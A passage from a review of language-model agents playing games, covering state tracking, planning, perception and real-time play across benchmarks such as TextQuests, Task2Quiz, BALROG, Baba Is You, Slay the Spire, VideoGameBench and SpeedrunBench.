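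Memory in the narrow sense cannot explain the cliff, because the model had all the text it needed. Phan and colleagues give examples of such failures but no rates, so we can't tell how much these failures reduced progress. The harness probably makes tracking harder, because when a model restores the game to an earlier step, the abandoned moves remain in its history. If it picked up a sword at step 80 and then restored step 60, its history still shows it picking up the sword, but it no longer has the sword. Restoring still helped, and it helped stronger models more, adding over 10 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

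The models in the table are more than a year old, and newer ones probably do better. In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced a dashboard on which Gemini 3 Pro led the text ranking, with Claude Opus 4.5 second on average. That ranking isn't a TextQuests result, because it combines text adventures with coding, systems administration and two kinds of reasoning. The 2026 LessWrong post *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* reports a smaller sign of progress. Claude Opus 5, running in the author's own harness, was the first model to solve a game with ten rooms, three keys and a rotating room, which the player turns with a crank after finding the crank's handle elsewhere. This is one win in one small game, but the rotating room is a good test of tracking because the map presumably changes during play.

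### Task2Quiz: asking agents about a world they have acted in

A model may know the map of *Zork* without having tracked anything. *Playing With AI* (2026), which tests chatbots on *Zork I*, acknowledges that their training data may include walkthroughs. The chatbots also had access to their earlier chats, which may have included maps from previous runs. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) avoid these problems with Task2Quiz, a method that generates new worlds and questions the agent about them afterwards.

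They used TextWorld, a program that generates small text adventures and has a full record of every room, object and lock. The easiest of their 30 worlds have 3 to 5 rooms and the hardest 16 to 20, with about 30 objects. In the first stage, the agent carries out a set of tasks, such as fetching an apple from the kitchen, which the researchers chose so that together they take the agent through as much of the world as possible. In the second stage, it answers questions of five types:

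- where an object is;
- whether two places are connected;
- in which direction one place lies from another;
- which key fits which lock;
- whether something is locked or open.

The benchmark has 224 tasks and 1,967 questions. To be fair to agents that missed something, the researchers attached to each question the minimum evidence needed to answer it. An agent that never entered the kitchen could not know that the apple was there, so the question is "non-answerable" for that agent.

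Liu and colleagues conclude that completing tasks is different from knowing the world. GPT-5.1 completed 68.8% of its tasks, the most of the four models, but had the lowest quiz score, 50.2%, when all four worked from their full histories. Qwen3-32B had the highest quiz score, 58.6%, but completed 34.4% of its tasks. GLM-4.6 completed 100% of its tasks in the easy worlds and a smaller share as the worlds grew, while its quiz score stayed fairly stable.

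The conclusion is reasonable, but these numbers may exaggerate the gap. The quiz score is calculated over all the questions, and the correct answer to each depends on what the agent saw, so "non-answerable" appears to count as correct when the agent hasn't seen the evidence. If so, an agent that stayed in the first room and called almost everything non-answerable would do very well. Qwen failed most of its tasks and probably saw less of each world, so its good score may partly reflect easier questions. A fairer comparison would give every model the same transcript and ask questions about it.

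The five types of question also differed in difficulty. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 68.4% on locations, which a single observation can often settle, and 27.6% on whether things were locked or open, which an agent usually has to discover by trying them. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a reluctance to explore, but under their rule an agent isn't penalised for not knowing about things it never tried. The wrong answers must therefore include cases where the agent lost track of evidence it had seen, or guessed when it should have recognised that it didn't know. Only the first is a failure of tracking, and the scores by type do not separate the two.

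Newer models show a similar gap on ARC-AGI-3's unexplained grid games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes runs in which a model beat a level but didn't benefit from it afterward. But the missing knowledge was mostly about how the game works, and less about where things were.

### Longer histories, notes and compaction

Letting a model keep more of its history prevents tracking failures caused by deleted observations, but not all tracking failures. At the cliff in *Wishbringer*, the directions were already in the context window, the text that a model can take in at once. A longer history also gives the model more text to work through, and Phan and colleagues saw models repeat old actions more often as the history lengthened. Long histories are also expensive. Over the 25 games without hints, o3 took in 471 million tokens to produce 10 million, although 450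 million of the input tokens came from a cache, which makes them much cheaper.

Another remedy is a memory system, which stores extracts or summaries and retrieves those that seem relevant. Liu and colleagues tested three such systems, each with three models. Task success fell in all nine combinations. With a system called Mem0, for example, GLM-4.6's success rate fell from 61.2% to 39.3%. Quiz scores fell in seven of the nine, mostly by a few points. The researchers suspect that summaries discard the small facts that tracking depends on. But the test put memory systems at a disadvantage, because the full history was probably short enough for a model to use directly. The reference solutions to all the tasks in one of the largest worlds add up to only about 70 moves. These results don't show whether memory systems help when the history is too long to fit.

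A model that writes notes for itself has to keep them up to date. The note "Lamp in the northern room" is correct only until the player picks up the lamp again. Updating notes may be easier than tracking the game without them because the notes are short, but an error in them can mislead the model on every later turn. Sinha and colleagues' results on running totals suggest that this danger is greatest for models that answer immediately.

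The most recent evidence is from Epoch AI's benchmark on *Earthborne Rangers*, a card game in which one playthrough of the tested part takes people two to four hours. When the history reaches a set length, the harness replaces it with something much shorter. Epoch AI encourages agents to take notes, since they have no other way to keep specific information when this happens. Even with notes, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed Epoch AI very little sign of learning over as many as 30 playthroughs, though this tests learning as much as state tracking.

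Epoch AI now compacts context at 250,000 tokens for every model except the Claude Fable series, the only one it has found to benefit significantly from a higher limit. For the other models, either the notes already hold what matters or the agents don't use the extra history. Game scores can't show which explanation is right, but asking the agents where things are in the game just before and just after a compaction would.

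## Planning and exploration over many moves

Planning means choosing an action by considering where later actions and replies will lead. It matters most when the move that looks best now ruins the game later, as in the small Sokoban puzzle below. The player (P) has to push the box (B) onto the goal (G) and cannot pull it. Walls are # and free squares are dots.

```
# # # # #
# . . G #
# P B . #
# . . # #
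# # # # #
```

The obvious first move, stepping right, makes the puzzle unsolvable. It pushes the box to the square just below the goal, where there is a wall to the right of the box and another below it. The player would have to stand inside one of those walls to push the box again. The solution takes six moves: down, right, up, left, up, right. The third move pushes the box into the top row, and the sixth pushes it along that row to the goal.

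Suppose a player judges positions only by the box's distance from the goal, and compares the positions that lie $d$ moves ahead. If $d$ is 1 or 2, the fatal push looks best, because nothing else brings the box closer so soon. If $d$ is 3, 4 or 5, the fatal push ties with the correct line. The correct line looks best only when $d$ reaches 6. With four possible directions per move, there are $4^6 = 4{,}096$ sequences of six moves. A computer can check them all instantly, but each further move multiplies the number by four. Looking far ahead therefore requires either a lot of computation or a good way of ignoring most sequences.

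A player can also solve this puzzle without planning. Someone who has seen it before can recall the six moves. An experienced Sokoban player knows not to push a box into a corner that isn't a goal, and can avoid the fatal push with this rule of thumb, without thinking about the other five moves. New puzzles make recall unlikely, but rules of thumb still work on them, so a solved puzzle is only indirect evidence of lookahead.

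Exploration means choosing an action for the information it will bring. Sokoban needs none, because the whole board is visible. In Coin Collector, a TextWorld game in the BALROG suite, the agent has to find a coin somewhere in a house it hasn't seen, and it can't work out which room to enter by looking ahead. A good method is depth-first search, in which the agent keeps entering new rooms and, at a dead end, returns to the last room with an untried door. Paglieri and colleagues found that agents instead wandered through rooms they had already visited and missed whole areas of the house. Depth-first search depends mainly on remembering which rooms have been visited, so this may be a failure of state tracking as much as of exploration.

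### BALROG

BALROG's six environments differ enormously in length:

| Environment | What the agent does | Turns to complete | Time for a person to master |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Follows written instructions on a grid, such as "go to the blue ball" | About 10 | Seconds |
| TextWorld | Explores and handles everyday objects by typing commands | About 100 | Minutes |
| Baba Is AI | Solves puzzles by pushing the words that make up the rules | About 100 | Hours |
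| MiniHack | Completes short tasks made from parts of NetHack, including mazes, corridor fights and Boxoban, a version of Sokoban | About 100 | Hours |
| Crafter | Gathers resources, makes tools and survives in a small world like that of Minecraft | About 1,000 | Hours |
| NetHack | Plays the full dungeon game | 10,000 to 100,000 | Years |

Paglieri and colleagues list exploration as a skill needed in every environment in their suite, but long-term planning only in Baba Is AI, MiniHack and NetHack. Half of the environments don't require much planning, so a model's average score over the suite is a poor measure of it.

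Each environment gives a score from 0 to 100. In BabyAI, Baba Is AI and MiniHack, an episode earns 100 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. Crafter gives partial credit for milestones, and TextWorld gives it for subtasks. A model plays each task between 5 and 25 times, with different random seeds, which determine the layout.

NetHack's own points system is a poor guide to how close a player is to winning, so Paglieri and colleagues replaced it with a measure based on the deepest dungeon level the agent reaches, from 1 to 50, and its highest experience level, from 1 to 30. This gives an agent some credit long before it wins. But an agent can gain dungeon levels just by finding the stairs, and it may arrive too weak to survive, so small differences between low scores are weak evidence about planning.

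The baseline tests were zero-shot: the model received the rules and a list of actions but no examples of good play. Examples would have used many tokens, since a record of one NetHack game can take more than 700,000. The limit of 16 observations, less than 0.2% of a 10,000-turn game, made planning difficult, especially because the model replied with only an action. It had nowhere to write down a plan, so it had to work out the same plan again on the next turn.

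The results from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 32.6% on the text version and GPT-4o 32.3%, well within the margin of error. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, averaged 6.7%. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 21.0%, partly because it scored zero on TextWorld, where Google's interface flagged the harmless prompts as unsafe. The best model on NetHack, o1-preview, scored about 1.5%.

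No model tested on Boxoban solved a single puzzle. This is the suite's best evidence that models look ahead poorly, because the game has no luck, the prompt includes the rules, and one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. However, the result only covers models that answer immediately. The study didn't have the budget to run its one reasoning model, o1-preview, on Boxoban. On NetHack, o1-preview made nearly three times as much progress as the next best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

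The other failures are harder to interpret. No model completed any of the MiniHack quests, in which an agent may have to cross a river of lava with a wand of cold or a ring of levitation. An agent can fail because it doesn't know what the wand does, never finds the wand, or doesn't think of the river when it picks the wand up, and only the last is a failure of planning. In Crafter, agents collected wood, made tools and fought, but didn't learn that they should build shelters before monsters came at night.

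### NetHack since 2024

To win NetHack, a player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon, carry it back to the top, cross several more worlds and offer it at the right altar. Players call this ascending. A character that dies stays dead, and the next game takes place in a new dungeon.

GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on 21 September 2026, after 37,140 game turns. Kenny believes this is the first recorded win by a language agent (*An LLM Beat NetHack*, 2026). It was Astra's third attempt, and it had nearly won on the first.

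Almost everything about the test differed from BALROG. Astra wrote its own harness, and Kenny neither wrote nor read the code. The harness showed the terminal screen with some added structure, let Astra send several moves at once, and included helper programs for the tedious parts of the game. Astra kept its memory in files and could look things up, including in NetHack's source code, which defines what every monster and object does.

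The win therefore shows that a model with these aids can complete a very long plan. It doesn't show how far ahead Astra looked on any one turn, because the files could hold the plan, the source code could supply the knowledge, and the helpers could handle routine stretches. The model probably contributed a good deal. In January, several models struggled with the game in a harness Kenny had built by hand. But both the model and the harness changed between January and September, so comparing the two results can't show how much each contributed.

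Luck is another possible explanation. A first win on the third attempt is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 1% to more than 80%. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) describes the wins so far, by hand-written bots and by AI, as narrow escapes that relied on lucky seeds and beginner-friendly characters. Astra played a dwarven Valkyrie, one of the easiest characters.

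Ryan and colleagues work at Antithesis, a company that makes software for finding bugs, and they present their own system as the remedy. It finds a winning path on nearly 80% of NetHack seeds within five minutes, with a median time of under two minutes on those seeds. But finding a winning path is easier than playing. This kind of search can return to an earlier point after a death and try something else, while a player has one life and can't test random outcomes in advance. An older bot, SWAGGINZZZ, got a similar advantage in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers. Neither result is much evidence about the kind of planning a language agent needs, because the agent has to act before it knows how things will turn out.

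### Baba Is You

*Baba Is You*, the commercial puzzle game on which Baba Is AI is based, involves no luck. The rules of each level are written on the board in blocks that the player can push. While the blocks WALL, IS and STOP are in a row, walls are solid. If the player pushes one of these blocks out of line, anything can pass through walls. The player may need a rule at first and have to break it later, or may push a block against the edge of the board and be unable to get it back.

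Migdał's *Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in August 2026 for the software company Quesma, reports tests of 24 models on the game's own levels. Each model had three attempts at each of the eight introductory levels. Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved every level every time. Models that solved at least seven of the eight could go on to the Lake, a harder set of 15 levels with one attempt at each. Four of those five models solved 14 Lake levels, while GPT-5.5, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 solved 13. With single attempts, a difference of one level means little. No model solved the last level, Sunken Temple.

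These puzzles differ from BALROG's, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. But these results are better evidence of planning than the NetHack win. Migdał checked whether the models already knew the solutions and found no sign that they did, although the game is popular. General knowledge of how the game works could still help, since players have written about that too.

The tests also provide some evidence that success depends on more than computing budget. Three Gemini models played the Lake in the same harness. Gemini 3.6 Flash spent \$269 and solved 6 levels, Gemini 3.1 Pro spent \$58 and solved 8, and Gemini 3.7 Flash spent \$56 and solved 14. Gemini 3.7 Flash spent more than half of its money on Sunken Temple, the hardest level, over four hours, and failed. A long attempt can still succeed, since the same model solved Two Doors after 2 hours 47 minutes.

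How a model divides its effort between thinking and acting seems to matter more. On the introductory levels, Claude Opus 5 took an average of 7 turns per attempt and wrote about 23,000 tokens. (A turn is one exchange with the harness and may include many moves.) Gemini 3.6 Flash took 92 turns, and Migdał describes it as acting a lot and thinking too little. Qwen3.8 27B took 9 turns but wrote 134,000 tokens per attempt. It succeeded in only 21% of attempts because it tried to work out the whole solution before testing anything on the board.

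Testing is a sensible, low-effort substitute for lookahead here. If a player isn't sure whether a rule applies to an object, they can find out with one push. Even a perfect plan will fail if the model has the rules wrong, but trying everything takes far too long on any level whose solution is more than a few dozen moves deep. The score alone doesn't separate planning from testing, but the number of turns and tokens roughly indicates which one a model relied on.

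### Slay the Spire

*Slay the Spire* is a single-player card game in which the player climbs a tower, choosing a route through a branching map of fights, shops and rest sites. The player starts with a small deck of weak cards and draws five cards each turn in a fight. Damage carries over from one fight to the next, and death ends the run.

Several rules make the player choose between safety now and strength later. After most fights, the player may add one of three cards to the deck. A mediocre attack card may help in the next fight, but it makes the good cards come up less often. A player who draws five cards a turn sees each card in a 10-card deck every two turns, but each card in a 30-card deck only every six. At a rest site, the player usually has to choose between healing and permanently improving a card. Resting restores 24 points to a player with a maximum health of 80, while improving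 a card restores none but helps in every later fight. Powerful optional enemies called elites can kill the player, but they leave behind relics, which have lasting effects. A player who always heals and avoids every elite tends to survive the early fights but reach the later ones with a weak deck.

The draws are random, so the player can't work out a winning sequence of moves in advance, which is possible in Sokoban. The player has to choose moves that will probably turn out well across many possible futures.

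In SpireClimb, an Epoch AI benchmark from October 2026, models play Slay the Spire by clicking on the screen, for long stretches and without help. Chen (2026) writes in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that leading models could barely beat the game "months ago", and Mantell and Stewart (2026) specify six months in *The Epoch Brief*. The best models now win more than 90% of runs at base difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra wins 98%. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20% and Astra 17%, and the other models win almost none.

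Trouble with the screen can't explain much of that drop, because a model that wins 98% of its runs at base difficulty can evidently read the cards and click on them. The harder setting leaves less room for mistakes, so a habit that does no harm at base difficulty can lose the run. One such habit may be caution. In the Japanese games magazine *Automaton*, Fujiwara (2026), in *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ*, reports research in which current models, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, struggled late in the game at the hardest difficulty and died from putting safety first. A player who gives too much weight to the next fight and too little to the final one would be expected to play this way, but a model could also do so because it has learned advice that suits easier settings.

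The game is nearly ten years old, and models know a lot about it. As a check, Epoch AI also tested them on *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest difficulty, compared with 17% on the original. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, and Mantell and Stewart estimate that top players win about 95% of runs there, compared with 85% on the original. Astra's win rate was still closer to theirs on the sequel, at more than a third of the top players' rate, up from about a fifth on the original. If Astra had relied mainly on memorised facts about particular cards, it should have done worse on the sequel. However, the sequel keeps much of the original's design, so general advice about the first game still applies.

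A program trained only for this game gives a better idea of what is possible. Amber Eye, by a programmer who uses the name 8e9f, learned in the manner of AlphaZero, starting with almost no knowledge of the game and learning from the outcomes of about 13.8 million games played over a month on one desktop computer. In *Amber Eye*, 8e9f reports that the program won 90 of 100 games as the Ironclad, one of the game's characters, at the hardest difficulty and with an additional final boss, the Heart, without knowing which cards or enemies chance would bring. In *『Slay the Spire 2』のアセンション10に“80％勝てるAI”は「石の加湿器」が大好きで、絶対に捨てゲーしない鬼メンタル。どこまで強くなる？*, Kaneko (2026) interviewed one of the researchers behind AlphaDefect, a system that wins 80% of runs at the sequel's hardest difficulty.

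| Game, at its hardest difficulty | Language models | Top human players (estimate) | Systems built for the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Slay the Spire* | GPT-6.1 Sol 20%, GPT-6 Astra 17% | 85% | Amber Eye 90%, with one character |
| *Slay the Spire 2* | GPT-6 Astra 35% | 95% | AlphaDefect 80% |

The comparison is loose. Amber Eye gets its information directly from the game software rather than from a screen, and a sample of 100 games can't show that it is better than the top human players. But Amber Eye and those players both win most of their runs, so bad luck can't explain most of the language models' defeats.

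Amber Eye combines search with a neural network that judges positions, so its wins can't be credited to looking ahead alone. It searches about 262,000 positions per move, far more than a language model could write out in its reasoning, and takes 30 to 60 minutes per game. The network's judgement comes from more games than any person could play in a lifetime. Measuring how much the search contributes would require running the same network with a much smaller search budget and seeing how far the win rate falls. People reach similar results with very little search, which suggests that good judgement about decks and routes can account for much of a player's success.

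### Chess and Four in a Row in Game Arena

When there is an opponent, a plan has to survive the replies. In Four in a Row, players take turns dropping pieces into columns, each piece falls to the lowest free square, and the first to line up four wins. Here X is to move, and the three rows above are empty:

```
3   .  .  X  X  .  .  .
2   .  O  O  O  .  .  .
1   .  O  X  X  .  .  .
    1  2  3  4  5  6  7
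```

Column 6 is the better move for X, although column 5 looks more attractive. Column 5 gives X three in a row at the bottom, with room for a fourth, but O then wins at once by dropping a piece on top of it to complete four in the second row. Column 6 leaves a gap in X's row, which X threatens to fill and win. O has to block in column 5, and X can then take the square above, which O needed. To prefer column 6, a player has to see O's reply and the move after it, or have learned the pattern from earlier games.

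Four in a Row, chess and checkers are among the ten games in Game Arena's suite as of November 2026. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares the demands of these games using ratings from 15 AI researchers who had not worked on the paper. Each rated the games they knew from 0 to 5 on six abilities, including search and planning. The raters agreed fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.745, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper then combines these ratings with each model's game results to profile the model's strengths.

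Such a profile assumes that models win a game by using the abilities people think it requires, which is doubtful for chess. A model can play a good opening from memory and choose many later moves by rule of thumb, and its wins would still count as evidence of planning in the profile. Its losses can also mislead, because repeated illegal moves forfeit the game regardless of the model's plan.

A chess rating in Game Arena is also relative. It is based on which models beat which others, so a model can rise because its rivals play badly. On the combined leaderboard for all ten games, the weakest model in a given snapshot is rated 0, and the ratings are not tied to those of human chess players. A high chess rating is good evidence that a model plays better chess than the others, but weaker evidence that it looks further ahead.

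Four in a Row allows a more direct test. Mathematicians have solved it on the standard board, where the first player can force a win, so a program can determine whether a move throws away a win or a draw and how many moves the opponent needs to prove the mistake. If a model avoided mistakes that lose within four moves but kept making ones that lose within ten, that would come close to measuring how far ahead it looks. Checkers is also solved, and it is a draw with best play by both sides. For chess, complete tables exist only for endings with seven or fewer pieces, which many games never reach.

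## Video games: reading the screen and acting in time

In most video games, the player has to find objects in a picture, turn an intention into button presses, and act before the scene changes. A chess harness removes these demands by describing the position in text, waiting for the model's reply, and making the exact move it specifies.

Suppose a character in a platform game is running towards a pit three squares away at four squares per second, so the player has 0.75 seconds to jump. A model that correctly plans to jump can still fail. It may misread the picture, place the pit five squares away and jump too late. It may tap the button for a tenth of a second when the jump needs a longer press. Or it may get both of these right but take ten seconds to reply, long after the character has fallen in. The score would be the same in all three cases, and also if the model had never planned to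 jump.

### VideoGameBench

VideoGameBench presents all of these problems at once. Its seven public test games are *Doom II*, *Kirby's Dream Land*, *Link's Awakening*, *Pokémon Crystal*, *Civilization*, *The Need for Speed* and *The Incredible Machine*. Its raw-screen rule excludes visual overlays, data from the game's memory and text that other software has read off the screen. The model sees the last few frames, keeps its own notes, and acts through key presses or mouse movements.

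To measure completion, Zhang and colleagues took checkpoint images from YouTube walkthroughs and used software to match them to frames as the model plays. The score for a game is the share of the walkthrough that comes before the furthest checkpoint reached. The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 0.48%. Each reached the first checkpoint of *Kirby's Dream Land*, worth 4.8%, and none in the other nine games.

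A person given the same information and controls completed the first levels of a few games, so the interface alone doesn't explain these scores. The transcripts suggest several causes, including misreading the screen and losing track of the game state. In *Doom II*, Gemini 2.0 Flash used up its ammunition on an enemy that was already dead. GPT-4o overwrote its notes on where it had been and kept travelling between the same areas. Measuring how much each problem matters requires tests that change one thing at a time.

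### Pictures compared with text

One way to isolate perception is to offer the same game with and without a picture. BALROG did this by adding an image of the current position to the usual text description, so the model lost no information. These are the average scores from 2024, in per cent:

| Model | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.6 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 22.6 |
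| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.3 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.0 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.4 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.6 | 14.9 |

The columns aren't quite comparable, because TextWorld has no pictures, so the second column probably averages five games instead of six. The Gemini models completed no TextWorld tasks, and without that game their text averages would rise to about 25.2% and 17.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's gain then almost disappears, and Gemini 1.5 Flash does worse with the image. The missing game is unlikely to explain GPT-4o's fall, since the model would have had to score about 81% on TextWorld to account for it. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that most models had learned from ordinary captioned images, which look little like a game grid, while Claude's training had included operating a computer from its screen.

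Later comparisons gave mixed results. *VisGym* (2026) presented four puzzles both as images and as drawings made of keyboard characters. GPT-5's success rate was often three to four times as high with the characters, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on one puzzle, got worse on another and hardly changed on two. On a puzzle about matchstick equations, every model did much better with the image, probably because digits built from keyboard characters are hard to read.

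In tests on Atari games, *See, Symbolize, Act* (2026) gave models the exact positions of objects along with the screen image, and scores consistently rose. The models had evidently been misjudging positions when they had only the image. Positions alone were not enough, however. In *Breakout*, GPT-4o scored 13 points with both the image and the positions, but none with only the positions.

By October 2026, a model could do better with images than with grids of numbers. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where a score of 100 roughly means needing no more actions than a first-time human player. In the official harness, the model scored 13.3 with frames given as grids of numbers and 47.3 with frames given as images. In the researchers' own harness, which lets the model retrieve and enlarge any earlier frame, the two formats did about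 equally well. A frame takes roughly 4,000 tokens as numbers and 308 as an image, so the numbers may have lowered the score mainly by leaving less room in the context for the game's history.

Current models can still misread pictures. On 39 questions about mazes and tangled lines, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 41.0% correctly, and 63.2% when it could enlarge parts of the picture.

### From an intention to a button press

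Zhang and colleagues also wrote three small practice games. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro clicked on all ten circles, so they could locate a target and hit it. In another, the player drags a circle along a path drawn on the screen. Claude completed one of ten and every other model completed none, although a member of the research team finished all three games through the same interface. Since the path is already drawn, poor planning is unlikely to explain these failures.

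A model might also choose an action but press the wrong keys for it. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 170 tasks in 34 browser games, which paused while the model computed its next move. Models either gave raw keyboard and mouse commands or chose named actions such as "jump", which the harness converted into fixed commands. Five models played both ways, and each one's average progress differed by at most two percentage points between the two methods, so having to find the right keys reduced their progress very little.

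The models still had trouble judging when to act, and were weak at games that require little except timing, such as *Stack*, in which the player drops a moving block onto a tower. Pausing the game doesn't remove this difficulty, because the block moves again as soon as the model acts. The best model completed 21.2% of all the tasks, compared with 55.3% for a student new to the games. Han and colleagues have since reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, in their harness, beats that student, though one novice is a weak baseline.

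The rules a harness uses to carry out a model's choices can affect results even when the model stays the same. *Where It Breaks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to play Pac-Man. The harness proposed routes, the model chose one, and the harness then walked it. Under the basic rules, the harness recalculated the route after every step. Under the improved rules, it kept to the chosen route unless it became dangerous, and checked more carefully that the player could escape afterwards. On one map with three extra lives, the same model cleared 40 of 64 games under the basic rules and 62 under the improved ones. Checking for an escape is partly planning, so the harness was also doing some of the planning.

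### What slow responses cost

The best score on VideoGameBench is 0.48% in real time and 1.6% on the paused Lite version, almost entirely because Lite scores are averaged over three games instead of ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same checkpoint in *Kirby's Dream Land* in both versions. That checkpoint scores 4.8%, which averages to 0.48% over ten games and 1.6% over three. On the games that the versions share, only GPT-4o's official score changed, from 0% to 4.8% on *Kirby's Dream Land*.

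Zhang and colleagues report that every model played considerably better when the game paused while it responded, but none got past the beginning of a game. Slow responses therefore made the models play worse, but other problems would have stopped them anyway.

Newer models score much higher when the game pauses until they act. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) contains 100 small games that require quick reactions and can run at any speed. In one, the player types a code by clicking keys that drift around the screen. GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 17% at a quarter of normal speed, 48% at a sixteenth, 57% at a sixty-fourth, and 75% when the game paused until the model acted. The goals and controls were the same throughout, so most of the failures at normal speed were due to time pressure.

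The designers rejected any game that a player could win without reacting in time, so the 9% isn't an estimate for video games in general. It is also low compared with the result of one of the researchers, who passed 9 of 20 while playing each game for the first time.

Extra reasoning helped Astra substantially only when the game was paused. Going from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting raised its pass rate from 58% to 75% with the game paused, but only from 8% to 9% at normal speed. Letting Astra write programs during play helped more at normal speed, raising its overall pass rate to 31%. One program found the drifting keys by comparing images and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. Writing such a program takes skill, but a different skill from reacting to the screen.

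Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, found a similar gap on 50 tasks, of which 20 are games and 30 imitate websites, such as a live auction. Claude Opus 5 completed 14% in real time and 70% with pauses, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 24% and 70%. Real-time results depend partly on how fast a company's computers happen to run the model. To remove that influence, the researchers also used a clock that charges for tokens. A reply of $n$ tokens delays the action by

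$$\Delta t = \frac{n}{\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is the number of tokens per second of game time, set to 64 in the main tests. In a game of Gomoku with ten seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash spent 1,501 tokens rechecking coordinates. That took 12.5 seconds in reality and would cost 23.5 on the token clock, so the move was too late on either.

On this real-time clock, Opus 5 completed 44% of tasks with little reasoning and 30% with a lot, although more reasoning helped it when the task paused. Kimi K3 improved from 24% to 36% with more reasoning on the same clock. To do well in real time, a model therefore has to judge how much to reason about each decision, which a paused game doesn't test.

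Speed alone isn't enough either. Jev 1.13, a model built for fast decisions, responds in under a second but completed only 8% of tasks in all three attempts. People completed 72.0% of the games, compared with 31.7% for the best model. They acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the models took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. On the web tasks, which have long instructions and unfamiliar rules, people completed only 7.3% and GPT-6 Astra completed 52.2%.

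### SpeedrunBench

*SPEEDRUNBENCH* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly an agent reaches a goal in a game and compares the result with the human world record. It can therefore distinguish between two models that both finish, which a completion score can't. It is named after speedrunning, the hobby of finishing games as fast as possible. The nine games include *Super Mario Bros.*, *Mario Kart 64*, *Civilization* and open-source games in similar styles. The goal is usually to complete a small part of the game, such as the first level or one lap.

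In the online setting, the agent sees the screen and chooses its next button presses. In *Pokémon Blue*, the goal is the first of eight gym badges, which the player wins by defeating a gym's leader. Three of the models reached it:

| Player | Frames to the first badge | Approximate game time | Multiple of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human record | about 40,435 | 11 minutes | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 45 minutes | 4.0 |
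| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 79 minutes | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 133 minutes | 11.8 |

A completion score would have rated these three runs equal. However, each button input advances the game by one frame under the benchmark's definition of a run, so the count appears to exclude a model's thinking time. If so, it measures detours and wasted presses, and a model that thinks for a minute before each perfect move would still get an excellent time.

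Two offline settings remove the screen. The agent writes the complete list of button presses for a run, the software replays it, and the agent revises the list over 200 rounds. It starts either from nothing or from a slow run that already works. Starting from the working run usually led to a worse result. On the first level of *Super Mario Land*, Opus 5 got down to 2,835 frames from nothing, but only to 5,385 from a 6,017-frame human run. The agents tended to refine the route they were given instead of looking for a better one.

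More testing largely fixed this problem. When the agent could try up to 200 versions per round, GLM 5.2 came within 3% of the *Super Mario Land* record after about 220,000 trials and 114 hours. This is impressive optimisation, but it requires being able to replay the game at will.

The starting run can also largely determine a score. On *Pokémon Blue*, every offline attempt began from Opus 5's online run, and none improved on it by more than 1%. All the models therefore took nearly four times as long as the record, which mostly reflects Opus 5's route. The online times are better evidence about the individual models, although with only one published time per model, a small difference between two models would mean little.

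### The public Pokémon runs

Pokémon became a popular public test in 2025, when Gemini and Claude played it on livestreams. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*. Fujinuma and colleagues report that it took 406.5 hours "over two attempts", which could mean the total or the length of one run.

Yet the same model failed to reach the first checkpoint of *Pokémon Crystal*, a very similar game, in VideoGameBench. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the help Gemini had on the livestream. The harness there gave it hints about the game as well as pathfinding and memory tools. The harness's developer changed it several times during the run and sometimes gave the model direct instructions. VideoGameBench allowed none of this. It also stopped runs that made too little progress, so Gemini had much less time to recover from getting stuck.

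Claude's livestream had its own set of aids, so the two public runs can't be used to rank the models. If one model finishes in half the time of another but has a tool that plots its route through every cave, the tool may account for the whole difference. Counting actions instead of hours doesn't help, because an action may be a single button press in one harness and a walk across the map in another. A fair comparison would run both models with each set of aids.

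SpeedrunBench's online runs from October 2026 come closer to that, because Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 all used the same harness and played to the same badge. Their times can be compared with each other, but not with Gemini's 406.5 hours, which covered the whole game with different help.

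## Hidden information: beliefs, bluffing and mixed strategies

A player who reads the screen perfectly can still lack relevant facts. In poker, the opponent's cards are hidden information, so a player has to rely on a belief, meaning a probability for each hand the opponent might hold.

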